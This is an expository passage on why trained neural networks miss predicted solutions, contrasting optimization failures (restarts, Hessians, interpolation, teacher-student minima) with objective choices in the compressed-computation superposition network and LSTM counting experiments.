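| 400 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| 500 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 | 120.7 | 113.3 |

At 500 examples, the dropped constant determines which solution comes out ahead. To check the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled weight settings according to their Bayesian probability and found that the majority changed from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. They advise against reading much into the comparison below 400 examples, where the formula is less reliable. The paper's probability model multiplies the squared error by one half, but the tabulated losses omit this factor. Including it would move the predicted crossing to about 1,300 examples, so the sampling presumably omitted it too.

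Given 300 examples, a pentagon is the more probable solution even though a hexagon has lower loss. But gradient descent does not sample solutions according to their probability, and it may not switch to the hexagon when given more data.

### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues trained their networks on 1,000 examples, enough for the hexagon to be the more probable solution. They started one set of runs near a square, with a little random noise, so that training would pass through several high-loss solutions early on. In another set, they trained 400 networks from weights drawn at random from the Bayesian distribution for 100 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values they had calculated. Some runs moved from a square to a pentagon, and some of those then moved to the pentagon with a positive spare bias. They never saw a run move from a pentagon to a hexagon.

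They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. Even if all 400 randomly started networks had passed through a pentagon and none had made the move, the chance per run could still be as high as about 0.75 percent. Fewer than 400 passed through one, so the upper limit is higher.

A run that ends at the pentagon with a positive spare bias has a loss 28 percent above the hexagon's, so it is a clear case of optimization failure. The toy model can represent a sixth feature in two dimensions. A researcher can show this without training anything, by writing down six evenly spaced directions of length 1.32053, setting every bias to −0.61814 and computing the loss. Someone who saw only the trained network might wrongly report that the model can't represent the sixth feature.

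This pentagon is also a true local minimum, since the loss rises in every direction except rotation. In the random sampling at 4,000 examples, most of the six runs started near this pentagon and rarely left it, and only one reached the hexagon. These experiments show that a run can get stuck at the pentagon, but because the starting points were unusual, they don't show how often ordinary training gets stuck there.

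### How many restarts are enough

If a researcher has no list of solutions to compare with, the obvious check is to train again from other seeds. Suppose each run finds the best solution with probability p, independently of the others. All N runs then miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N

Bringing this below 5 percent takes five runs when p is 0.5, 59 when p is 0.05, and 299 when p is 0.01.

When every run has failed, the same formula gives an upper limit on p. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives p close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 20 failures, the success rate could still be as high as about 15 percent, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3 percent. Elhage and colleagues kept the best of 1,000 networks, which would leave a 37 percent chance of missing a solution that training finds once in a thousand runs.

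It's often unclear whether a run has succeeded, because the lowest possible loss is usually unknown. The limit of 3/N also applies only to the training procedure that produced the runs, and another optimizer or learning rate may have a very different success rate.

### Failed runs with and without a trap

Even a high failure rate does not show that a network has bad local minima. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, but training sometimes fails. Researchers had reported local minima in this network's loss landscape, but in 1998 Leonard Hamey proved that those minima do not exist.

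Training on this problem still sometimes failed. In *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) trained XOR networks with two smooth hidden neurons. Gradient descent solved the problem in 90 percent of runs, and Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, solved it in 79 percent. If Hamey's result applies to their version of the network, something other than a local minimum caused the other runs to fail. Those runs may have reached a plateau where progress is too slow. Another possibility, which Świrszcz and colleagues describe in a related example, is that the weights keep growing as a smooth neuron approximates a sharp step, so training stops on its way to a minimum infinitely far away.

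Świrszcz and colleagues also constructed datasets on which training does get trapped. The simplest uses a single ReLU neuron, whose output can be scaled and shifted, to fit five points: (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The neuron can fit the three rightmost points perfectly and output zero for the others, with a total squared error of 18. If it instead responds only to the leftmost point and fits it perfectly, the error is 14. They proved that the first solution is a local minimum, so small steps downhill can't lead from it to the second, in which the neuron is active to the left of its threshold instead of the right.

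Another dataset places the four XOR points closer together. With three smooth hidden neurons, Adam failed in every run and gradient descent succeeded in every run. A researcher who only used Adam could have restarted it many times and wrongly concluded that this network can't solve the problem.

### Testing the solution that training found

Some tests examine a single trained network instead of a collection of runs. The one that requires the least computation is the gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes of the loss. If the norm is large on the full training set, training has not converged. A value near zero is much less informative. In the six-feature model, the norm is exactly zero at all 18 families of critical points, whose losses range from 0.048 for the hexagon to 0.333 for a network that outputs only zeros. It also approaches zero on long plateaus and when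 the weights drift towards infinity.

Researchers distinguish a minimum from a saddle by looking at the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how the loss curves along a set of perpendicular directions. A critical point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, but not if any is negative, because the loss then falls along the corresponding direction.

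Świrszcz and colleagues used this test on a network with two smooth hidden neurons and a dataset of ten points. They had moved the points until a chosen setting of the weights became a critical point. All nine eigenvalues of the Hessian were positive, from about 0.0008 to 6.4, so the setting was a local minimum. Its loss was 0.578, and it classified only four of the ten points correctly. Another setting had a loss of 0.382 and classified eight correctly. The Hessian describes the loss only near the minimum, so it could not have shown that a better setting existed elsewhere.

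Eigenvalues of zero are harder to interpret. The plain pentagon has 14 positive eigenvalues, four zeros and no negative ones. One zero comes from rotation, which doesn't change the loss, and the other three belong to the unused sixth feature. Raising that feature's bias from a negative value has no effect on the loss until the bias reaches zero, after which the loss falls steadily to 0.0618. Training can therefore reach a better solution without the loss ever rising, even though the Hessian at the pentagon has no negative eigenvalues.

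In ReLU networks, the ReLU's kink at zero causes a further difficulty. At the square, the second derivatives depend on the side of approach, so there is no single Hessian to compute. For this reason, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, tested solutions by adding small random changes to the weights and continuing to train. In networks exactly large enough for their task, training stayed very close to the original solution. When they added a spare neuron to the same solutions, training moved away, showing that the solutions were no longer stable.

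The result of this test depends on the size of the random changes. If the pentagon's spare bias is −2 and the changes are around 0.1, the network will stay on the flat part of the loss landscape, where the gradient for the sixth feature's weights is zero. The solution will then look stable even though there is a way out. Changes big enough to escape every trap would erase most of what the network had learned, so the test would be little different from a restart.

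Interpolation compares two solutions by measuring the loss along the straight line between them:

w(α) = (1 − α)w₀ + αw₁

Here w₀ and w₁ are the two sets of weights, and α goes from 0 to 1. If the loss falls all the way from a trained network to a better one, no barrier separates them and the training run stopped too early. But a rise along the line does not prove there is a barrier. For example, a hexagon and the same hexagon turned by 180 degrees both have a loss of 0.048. Halfway along the line between them, all six directions cancel to zero and the loss is 0.333, but rotating one into the other keeps the loss at 0.048 throughout.

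Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, found the same problem in linear networks. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights gives the right answer whenever their product is 1. The settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both perfect, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product is about 1.56. A curved path that lowers the first weight while raising the second, keeping the product at 1, connects the two settings without any error. Before interpolating, researchers should therefore rotate or reorder one network's weights to match the other's as closely as possible. If the error still rises between the two networks, they should also try curved paths.

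Goodfellow and colleagues mainly used interpolation to compare networks before and after training. In most of the models they examined, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the initial weights to the trained ones. In one model, the line crossed a local minimum with a high loss, but the training run had gone around it. The loss along the line can therefore differ from the loss along the path that training took. They studied only networks that performed well, so their results do not show that obstacles are rare in networks that failed.

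### How much seeds differ, and how width changes this

An informal test in 2026 trained a similar toy model with two hidden dimensions from 20 seeds. Only about a quarter of the runs followed the textbook course, in which the network stays on a plateau and then suddenly makes full use of its second dimension. About one in five got permanently stuck in a poor solution. With so few runs, the true share of textbook runs could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent, but a single seed would clearly have been a poor guide to the model's behavior.

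The local learning coefficient was also tested as a way to detect when a network forms new structure. The estimated coefficient was higher during the sudden change when that change was clean. But over all of training, it drifted about three times as much at a sparsity where no such change occurs, so a moving coefficient alone is not good evidence that new structure is forming.

The coefficient is difficult to estimate even where its exact value is known. Chen and colleagues obtained 7.7 for the pentagon (exact value 7), 9.9 for the pentagon with a positive spare bias (exact value 8.5) and 9.0 for the hexagon (exact value 8.5). Their method takes a short random walk around the current weights and measures how far the loss rises. At some high-loss solutions, the walk moved to a solution with lower loss and produced a negative estimate, although the true coefficient cannot be negative.

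Huang and colleagues studied more systematically how often training reaches the best solution. They used a fixed network, the teacher, to label random inputs, and trained a second network, the student, to reproduce the labels. Both were two-layer ReLU networks. A student with as many hidden neurons as the teacher can match it exactly, for a loss of zero. With 17 hidden neurons in each network, only 13 percent of 10,000 simulated runs reached zero loss.

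Most of the other runs ended at one of a few distinct loss values. Each value corresponds to a particular number of student neurons pointing away from the teacher neurons they should match. The remaining neurons adjust to cancel much of the resulting error, which keeps the reversed neurons from turning around. The most common outcome, in 29 percent of the runs, was a network with two reversed neurons. Someone inspecting these networks would repeatedly find the same orderly arrangement and might easily mistake it for the way such networks solve the task. Optimization failures can look orderly and can be more common than the best solution.

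Adding a few neurons to the student makes these failures much rarer.

| Student neurons (teacher has 17) | Runs that reached zero loss | Restarts for 95% confidence of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.1% | 22 |
| 18 | 59.3% | 4 |
| 19 | 99.6% | 1 |

Adding one spare neuron eliminated the minima with a single reversed neuron, but some minima with two or more remained. Huang and colleagues found that the remaining minima are not simply old ones with an unused neuron attached, so a researcher can't find them all by studying the smaller network. In a separate comparison of optimizers, they report that plain gradient descent with two spare neurons succeeded 77.5 percent of the time, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Świrszcz and colleagues saw the same trend on XOR with ReLU neurons, where gradient descent succeeded in 23 percent of runs with two hidden neurons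 and 89 percent with seven.

Adding hidden dimensions to the toy model changes the best solution as well as the chance of reaching it. Still, seeds seem to matter much less in large versions. Guo and colleagues used toy models with 10,000 features and, in one detailed example, 200 hidden dimensions. They repeated several of their settings with ten seeds, and the differences in the loss and in the share of features represented were too small to see in their plots, so they used a single seed for most of their other experiments. This may be partly because both measures are totals over thousands of features, so a few badly placed features hardly affect them. Two networks can have the same totals and still differ in which features they leave out.

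Ten seeds that gave matching results could also all have missed the same better solution. Guo and colleagues had a stronger check for a version of the model in which they forced every feature direction to have the same length. The Welch bound is a lower limit on the average squared overlap between such directions, and the trained networks reached it at every setting tested. Training therefore did not fail by leaving more average squared overlap than necessary, but the loss also depends on how the overlaps are distributed, which the bound does not determine.

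## One hundred functions from fifty neurons: an anomaly caused by the task

Training sometimes finds a very good solution to a problem the researchers did not mean to set, and better training can't correct this. A small network from 2025 first seemed to confirm a prediction about superposition because of an unnoticed term in its labels. When researchers removed the term, the prediction seemed to fail until they also changed the loss.

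The prediction concerns computation in superposition, or computing more nonlinear functions than the network has neurons. The toy models discussed so far only store features and rebuild them, while real networks also compute with them. If features are sparse, several functions might share a neuron for the same reason that several features can share a dimension. Theorists had designed such networks by hand, but few examples had come from training.

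### A loss that looked too low

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on a task with 100 inputs. Each input xᵢ was zero with probability 0.99 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The correct output for each input was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The network had a residual connection, which adds a layer's input directly to its output, so the xᵢ term needed no neurons. The 50 neurons had to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

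An obvious strategy is to give 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignore the other 50. This naive solution makes no error on the functions it serves. On an ignored function it outputs 0 instead of ReLU(x), so the squared error is x² when x is positive and 0 when x is negative. The average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and x is positive half the time, so an ignored function has an average error of 1/6. Averaging over the served and ignored functions gives

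½ × 0 + ½ × 1/6 = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833

This figure is the loss per feature, meaning the mean squared error divided by the probability that a feature is active. The trained network reached about 0.06.

The network also treated all the inputs nearly alike. For each input, setting it to 1 and the rest to 0 gave a matching output of about 1.6 instead of the correct 2. The naive solution would have produced 2 for half of the inputs and 1 for the others. Each function also relied on several neurons, which each contributed to several functions. Together with the loss below the naive level, this made the network look like an example of computation in superposition.

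Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead. Unusually, the network's inputs entered the residual connection through a fixed random embedding with 1,000 dimensions. They chose that width because the trained network beat the naive baseline there, whereas narrower embeddings caused more interference and a worse loss. They provisionally assumed that the slightly noisy residual connection helped training find the good solution but was not what made the solution good.

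They had built the network to test a method that splits a network's weights into components that each do one thing, and the method found a component for each of the 100 functions. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, later applied a newer method to the same network and concluded that its output weights form a single component, rather than a separate one for each function as reported earlier. Testing such a method requires a network whose structure researchers already know, and they did not know the structure of this network.

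### The extra term in the labels

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, worked out what the residual connection contributed. The embedding gives each input its own random vector eᵢ of length 1. The residual connection carries the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its input, and the network reads output i as the component of that sum along eᵢ. If the vectors were exactly at right angles, the reading would be xᵢ. Random vectors are only nearly at right angles, so the reading is

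xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (eᵢ · eⱼ) xⱼ

The correct output is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Subtracting what the residual connection already supplies leaves the part that the neurons have to produce:

ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here Mᵢⱼ is −eᵢ · eⱼ when i ≠ j and zero when i = j. The neurons are therefore trained to compute ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M adds a little of every other input to each label. The algebra is exact, so a plain network with one layer of neurons and no residual connection has the same training problem when given these labels.

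The entries of M are small. With 1,000 dimensions, their typical size is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. But each active input affects 99 other labels, which adds about 0.033 per feature to the loss of a network that ignores the mixing term. The naive solution would therefore have a loss of about 0.116 on the network's actual task, so 0.0833 was the wrong baseline. Bhagat and colleagues noted that the naive solution would need adjusting for the mixed labels and kept the 0.0833 line only for comparison with the original result. The correction makes the trained network's loss of 0.06 look more impressive, but the network may have done well on the mixing term rather than on the 100 ReLUs.

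### Three tests of the mixing matrix

In the first test, Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero and trained on clean labels. With sparse inputs, the network no longer beat the naive loss. When they filled M with random numbers unrelated to an embedding, the network beat the naive loss again, and a random symmetric matrix reproduced the original results almost exactly.

They then varied the typical size of M's entries from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03 and rose after that, whereas ordinary label noise would be expected to raise it from the start. The original embedding happened to produce entries close to the best size. This may also explain why narrower embeddings had done worse, since 100 dimensions would give entries of about 0.1, well above the best size. If so, a much wider embedding would also lose the advantage, because it would have less interference. Training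 with a wider embedding would therefore have been a simple way to discover the problem.

Neither result rules out the original assumption about training. Suppose a solution computing all 100 ReLUs exists on clean labels, but gradient descent finds it only with the help of M. Removing M would then remove the advantage, and a moderately larger M might help more. The failure on clean labels would be an optimization failure, like the pentagon that never becomes a hexagon.

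In the third test, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network on mixed labels, then switched to clean labels and continued training. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above it. If M had only guided the network to a good solution, the loss on clean labels would have been below 0.0833 from the first step, and nothing would have pushed gradient descent away from that solution. The weights must therefore have depended on M.

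This transfer test resembles starting training at a hand-built solution, except that an earlier training run supplies the starting point. It can therefore only rule out the solution that the earlier run found. A different set of weights, too far away for continued training to reach, might still compute all 100 ReLUs on clean labels. Shi and colleagues also point out that the curves in these experiments come from single runs, with no seeds or error bars reported. This matters less for the abrupt jump in the transfer test than for the exact size at which M helps most.

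The solution a network learns depends on the sparsity of its training inputs. The earlier suspicion that it hardly did arose because the original experiments evaluated each network only at the sparsity used to train it. When Bhagat and colleagues evaluated the networks across a range of sparsities, those trained on sparse inputs did clearly worse on dense ones. Networks trained on dense inputs had found a different solution, which serves about half of the features and adds a constant offset to the rest.

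### Why mixed labels are easier to fit

A network with two inputs and one neuron shows how adding unrelated inputs to the labels can make them easier to fit. Suppose the labels are ReLU(x₁) + mx₂ and ReLU(x₂) + mx₁, with m positive, and only one input is active at a time. The neuron reads both inputs and writes the same amount to both outputs.

An active input of 1 calls for an output of 1 in its own place and m in the other. The neuron's best compromise is (1 + m)/2 in both places, which has a squared error of (1 − m)²/2. When m is zero, the error is ½. A network that serves one input perfectly and ignores the other has errors of 0 and 1, so its average is also ½. As m grows, the two correct outputs become more alike and sharing the neuron gets cheaper. A negative input leaves the neuron at zero and costs m², so a large m eventually does more harm than good. Over all inputs, the loss per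 feature is

[(1 − m)²/2 + m²] / 6

It starts at 0.0833, falls to 0.0556 at m = 1/3, and returns to 0.0833 by m = 2/3. Bhagat and colleagues found a curve of the same shape for 100 inputs.

The example also fits the trained network's weights. The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions that the matrix I + M stretches most, where I is the identity matrix. In the two-input example, the shared neuron uses the direction that I + M stretches by 1 + m, and only the direction stretched by 1 − m is lost. A rough calculation extends the example to 100 inputs and 50 neurons, assuming a random symmetric M, one active input at a time and neurons that stay at zero for negative inputs. It gives a best size of about 0.028 for M's entries and a loss of about 0.063 at that size, close to the experimental values.

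This is only a sketch of the mechanism. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain it, and their title includes the word "probably". They constructed weights directly from a factorization of M, and these achieved a loss below 0.0833 over a range of sizes. But the loss was still higher than the trained network's, and the constructed weights were less sparse than the trained ones.

### Squared error gives no reason to share neurons

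On clean labels, a short argument covers the weights that the transfer test could not. If only one input is active at a time, as before, the network's outputs for a positive input are proportional to that input's size, because the network has no biases. Setting each input to 1 in turn gives 100 lists of 100 outputs, which form a 100 × 100 table. For a perfect network, this table would be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

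Every output passes through 50 neurons, so each column of the table is a combination of the same 50 lists of numbers, and the table is a matrix of rank at most 50. By the Eckart-Young theorem, such a matrix differs from the 100 × 100 identity by a total squared error of at least 50, or ½ per input. The loss per feature is then at least ½ × 1/6, which equals the naive loss of 0.0833.

The naive solution is therefore optimal under squared error when inputs are active one at a time, so no optimizer or number of restarts could have found a better one. The argument does not strictly cover examples with two or more active inputs, which make up about a quarter of examples at the original sparsity. But Bhagat and colleagues found that networks trained with exactly one active input behaved very similarly to those trained at the original sparsity, so the bound is probably a good guide at that sparsity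 too.

In a 2026 LessWrong post, two authors writing as Linda and Phil reached a similar conclusion when they compared ways of storing features in fewer dimensions and recovering them with a linear readout. For three features in two dimensions, they compared placing the features at the corners of an equilateral triangle with giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third. With one feature active at a time, the two codes have exactly the same squared error. They found another tie for four features in three dimensions. They suspected that all codes that use every dimension tie in this setting, but had no proof they were confident in. The rank argument proves this, because with the best linear readout, any such code for T features in D dimensions has a total squared error of T − D.

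They also trained small networks five times with each of several losses. When one feature was active at a time, only squared error failed to produce a consistent arrangement, and it often put two features almost on top of each other. A tie means that superposition is possible under squared error, but any other influence on training can determine the outcome.

In the original toy model, by contrast, sharing a dimension lowers the squared error for two rare features. That model applies a ReLU after reading the features out, which removes the negative interference. The compressed-computation network applies its ReLU before the readout, so all the interference that reaches the outputs stays there.

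### Changing the exponent

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the creators of the compressed-computation model, responded to the negative result by suggesting a loss that penalises large errors more heavily. He argued that such a loss might favour computation in superposition, which does many things at low precision. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, which makes M zero, and replaced the square of each error with its fourth power.

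The fourth power changes the comparison between a few large errors and many small ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total when squared. When raised to the fourth power, the single error still counts as 1, but the hundred small ones add up to only 0.01. The two-input network shows the effect on sharing:

| Labels and loss for two inputs and one neuron | Neuron serves one input | Neuron serves both inputs |
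|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, squared error | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Mixed labels with m = 1/3, squared error | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Clean labels, fourth power | 0.050 | 0.013 |

For a general loss exponent q on clean labels, an active input of 1 adds an average of ½ to the loss if the neuron serves one input, and 2 × (½)^q if it serves both. These are equal when q is 2. Sharing gives a lower loss when q is larger and a higher loss when q is smaller.

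The experiments with 100 inputs and 50 neurons showed the same threshold. To measure how evenly a network treats its features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the coefficient of variation of the squared error, which is its standard deviation across features divided by its mean. If half the features have no error and the other half have equal error, the coefficient is 1. Training with squared error gave a coefficient of 0.999, so the network had again found the naive solution. Training with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 gave coefficients between 0.028 and 0.046, which varied by at most 0.003 across ten seeds. The paper does not report results for exponents below 2, where the small example predicts the naive solution.

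An even spread of errors is weak evidence by itself, because the original network also treated its inputs alike while relying on M. The new experiments have no M, and their total loss supports the same conclusion. With a fourth-power loss, the naive solution's loss is about 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a constant offset for the ignored features lowers the ratio only to about 26.

### What the network learned

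Each of the 100 inputs activates its own set of five to seven of the 50 neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The weights from an input are around 0.34 to the neurons in its codeword and around −0.02 to the rest. The output weights are close to the scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them. Two codewords may share a neuron or two, but the output weights can still separate their inputs using the neurons they don't share.

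To test whether the set of active neurons identifies an input, they took the activation values produced by one input and placed them on the neurons of another input's codeword. They did this for every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length. The largest output always belonged to the second input, which confirms that the pattern of active neurons determines which output responds. The test was fairly mild, though, because the weights within codewords vary by less than a fifth around their average, so the transplanted values were never very unusual.

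A stronger test is to rebuild the network from the description. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the list of neurons in each codeword and replaced all the weights with a formula that has three adjustable numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of the pseudoinverse used for the output. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one, compared with 56 times for a random network.

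The choice of codewords hardly matters. Artificial codes with five neurons per input reached 1.12 times the trained loss if they used every neuron equally often and their codewords overlapped little. In the earlier cases, hand-built weights reached a lower loss than the trained ones, which showed that training had failed. Here no artificial code beat the trained network, so the comparison gives no sign of an optimization failure. The remaining 12 or 13 percent gap in loss comes from variations in the individual weights, which are only partly explained. For example, neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights.

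The network's outputs are too small. For a single active input, they are on average 0.81 times the correct value, which limits the leakage into other outputs. This number also makes it possible to calculate how the new solution would score under the old loss. With 100 inputs, 50 neurons and one active input at a time, a network whose outputs are on average s times the correct value has a squared-error loss per feature of at least

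(1 − 2s + 2s²) / 6

At s = 0.81 this is 0.115, well above the naive loss of 0.0833. Squared error is therefore lower for the network that ignores half of its inputs, while the fourth-power loss is lower for the one that handles them all. On clean labels, training with squared error had found a solution at or very near the best available, so the objective, not the optimizer, was the reason the predicted solution did not appear.

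### Whether the new objective is a fair test

A researcher who changes the loss until the expected structure appears could confirm almost anything. This case is better because Bushnaq gave the reason for the change before anyone ran the experiment, every tested exponent above 2 worked, and squared error is the exact point at which sharing stops helping in the small example. Squared error was also a convention rather than part of the prediction, since a request to "compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons" leaves open how to weigh many small errors against a few complete failures.

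Even so, the prediction is now narrower: networks compute in superposition when the features are sparse and the objective penalizes large errors heavily enough. Few networks in practice train on the fourth power of the error. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct next token a low probability. In Linda and Phil's small storage experiments, cross-entropy produced the clearest superposition when one feature was active at a time. This result is encouraging, but it concerns storage rather than computation.

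The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of the original paper, the critique and the version with the new loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the training with 1,000 features and 500 neurons and again found evenly spread errors, with a coefficient of 0.06, but they did not check whether the larger network used the same kind of code. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) provides independent support. A small ReLU network learned to give each token in a large vocabulary a sparse binary code over its neurons, though it only had to identify which inputs were active, not reproduce their sizes.

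Other tasks lead to other codes. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 binary inputs, usually with three inputs active at a time. The standard network had 1,000 neurons. In 2024, Kaarel Hänni and colleagues had proposed a design in which each neuron connects to only a small random subset of the inputs, but the trained networks connected every neuron to every input, using one of two weights. In a typical neuron, about three quarters of the inputs had a weight near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25.

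For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into groups by which of the two weights they give each input. Adding the average activities of the groups that give both inputs the same weight, and subtracting those of the groups that give them different weights, produces a signal that is large only when both inputs are active. The other active inputs add noise, which largely averages out over many neurons. Newgas estimates that the dense code is less noisy than the sparse design when few inputs are active. Weight decay during training also favours spreading each computation over many neurons.

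The objective needed adjusting here too, because almost all pairs are inactive in any example. Newgas increased the weight of the rarer cases until pairs with zero, one and two active inputs contributed equally to the loss. Even then, a network whose first layer stayed at its random starting values learned a similar readout, and its loss was worse only by a constant factor. Much of the result may therefore come from what a linear readout can extract from random neurons rather than from anything the neurons learned. The broad prediction that neurons can serve many functions held in these networks, but the specific sparse design did not appear. A researcher who had treated that design as the framework's only prediction would have recorded a counterexample.

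## Counting networks and sparse autoencoders: when training moves away from the correct solution

Researchers can build the predicted solution by hand and compute its loss on the full training objective, including any penalties, without training anything, as with the hexagon in the toy model. They can also start training from it, much as in the transfer test on clean labels. If the predicted solution has a lower loss than the trained network and training stays there, the original search failed. If training leaves it for a lower loss, the predicted solution is not optimal for that objective, and restarts are unlikely to help.

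| Loss of the predicted solution, compared with the trained network | Training from the predicted solution | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Stays | The search failed |
| Lower | Leaves for a still lower loss | The search failed, and the objective favours a third solution |
| Higher | Leaves for a lower loss | The objective favours something else |
| Higher | Stays | The predicted solution may be a local minimum, but the objective favours the trained one |
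| Equal | Stays | The loss does not decide between them |
| Any | Leaves, and the loss rises | The steps may be too large or too noisy |

Training that moves away from the correct solution is weak evidence about the objective, because a minimum can be too narrow for the learning rate. In a direction where the loss has second derivative c, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. The weights therefore move away whenever η is greater than 2/c, even if they started almost exactly at the minimum. Random batches of data can have a similar effect. Adam adds another difficulty because its first steps are about the same length whether the gradient is tiny or large. A researcher should repeat the run with smaller steps and the full training set before drawing any conclusions.

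A network's weights can also stay where they started because that point is a saddle, or because a neuron at the flat end of its range passes on almost no gradient, so it helps to change the weights slightly before training. If the weights do move away, the network's structure needs checking as well as its loss, because hand-built weights are often clumsy and training may improve them without replacing the predicted mechanism.

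### A network that counts

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied networks that should learn to count. Their training strings have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. The network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. After an a, another a follows with probability 0.7 and the first b with probability 0.3. Once the b's begin, a network that has counted the a's can predict everything that follows.

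The counting network is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one symbol to the next. Its gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the memory it keeps, how much new information it adds, and how much it passes on. In the hand-built version, the gates for keeping and adding are fully open, and one memory entry goes up by 1 for every *a* and down by 1 for every *b*. The network predicts the end of the string when this entry returns to zero, which works for strings of any length.

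Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, starting weights, penalties and other settings. The network with the best validation loss was correct up to 72 a's, although its training strings had at most 21. At 73, its count had leaked enough that it began to accept strings with one b missing. Its accuracy on strings with up to 1,500 a's was 77.3 percent, versus 100 percent for the hand-built network.

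To test whether the objective was responsible, Lan and colleagues computed the loss on a grid of points around each network. They compared plain cross-entropy with three objectives that add a penalty to it: the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1), the sum of their squares (L2), or the length of a code that describes the network.

| Objective | Lowest loss near the hand-built network | Lowest loss near the best trained network |
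|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.1 × L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.1 × L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Only the description-length objective had its lowest value on the grid at the hand-built network. With L1 and L2, the lowest points nearby were networks that counted less well. Lan and colleagues concluded that networks fail to learn exact counting because of the usual objectives rather than bad luck in training.

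The ranking is clear for L1 and L2, but the penalties were extremely strong. A network with all its weights at zero assigns each of the three symbols a probability of one third, so its cross-entropy is 1.10 and its penalty is zero. Even at the weakest setting tested, this network has a much lower loss than either network in the table. Six of the seven penalty settings in the search used L1 or L2 at this strength or higher, so only 480 of the 3,360 configurations gave training a reasonable objective. The search also used a single learning rate.

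The hand-built network was at a further disadvantage because many of its weights are 127 or larger, to hold the gates fully open or shut. Lan and colleagues chose 127 partly because it has a short code, so the design already suited the description-length objective. Smaller weights would have narrowed the gap. But a gate reaches exactly 1 only as its weights grow without limit, so any penalty on their size pulls training away from perfect counting.

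Under plain cross-entropy, the two networks have the same loss to three decimal places. The trained network is therefore not an optimization failure on this objective, but the objective hardly favours it either. Training on strings with at most 21 a's puts little pressure on the network to count exactly to 73. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) supports this explanation. In its experiments, the trained weights of simpler recurrent networks never met the exact conditions for counting, but they came closer as the training sequences grew from two to eight symbols.

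### Starting from the correct network

Lan and colleagues did not train from their hand-built network, but all three later joined a team that ran this test. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started from networks that solved their tasks exactly or almost exactly. Some were hand-built, and earlier searches had found the others.

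With gradient descent and no penalty, the networks changed only slightly on the three languages tested. The training loss fell by less than 0.2 percent, and the gap between the test loss and the optimum grew by at most 0.2 percentage points. Changes this small could come from fitting chance patterns in the training sample while the counter stays intact. With an L1 or L2 penalty, the test loss rose to as much as 5 percent above the optimum.

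These test losses can't show whether the networks still count correctly on long strings. Abudy and colleagues included strings with more than 1,000 a's in one test set but weighted each string by its probability. Strings with 73 or more a's have a combined probability of about five in a trillion, so a network could fail on all of them without visibly changing its score.

Gradient descent cannot minimize the description length, because that length jumps as the weights change. The code represents each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes 13 bits, while the smaller weight 0.02234 (1,117/50,000) takes 57. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which changes networks at random and keeps those that score better.

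The difference was clearest for a language of correctly nested parentheses and square brackets. When the algorithm could change only the weights and had no penalty, it moved from the correct network to one that fitted the training sample better but had a test loss 19.5 percent above the optimum. With the description-length objective, the losses stayed the same and the code shrank from 579 to 490 bits.

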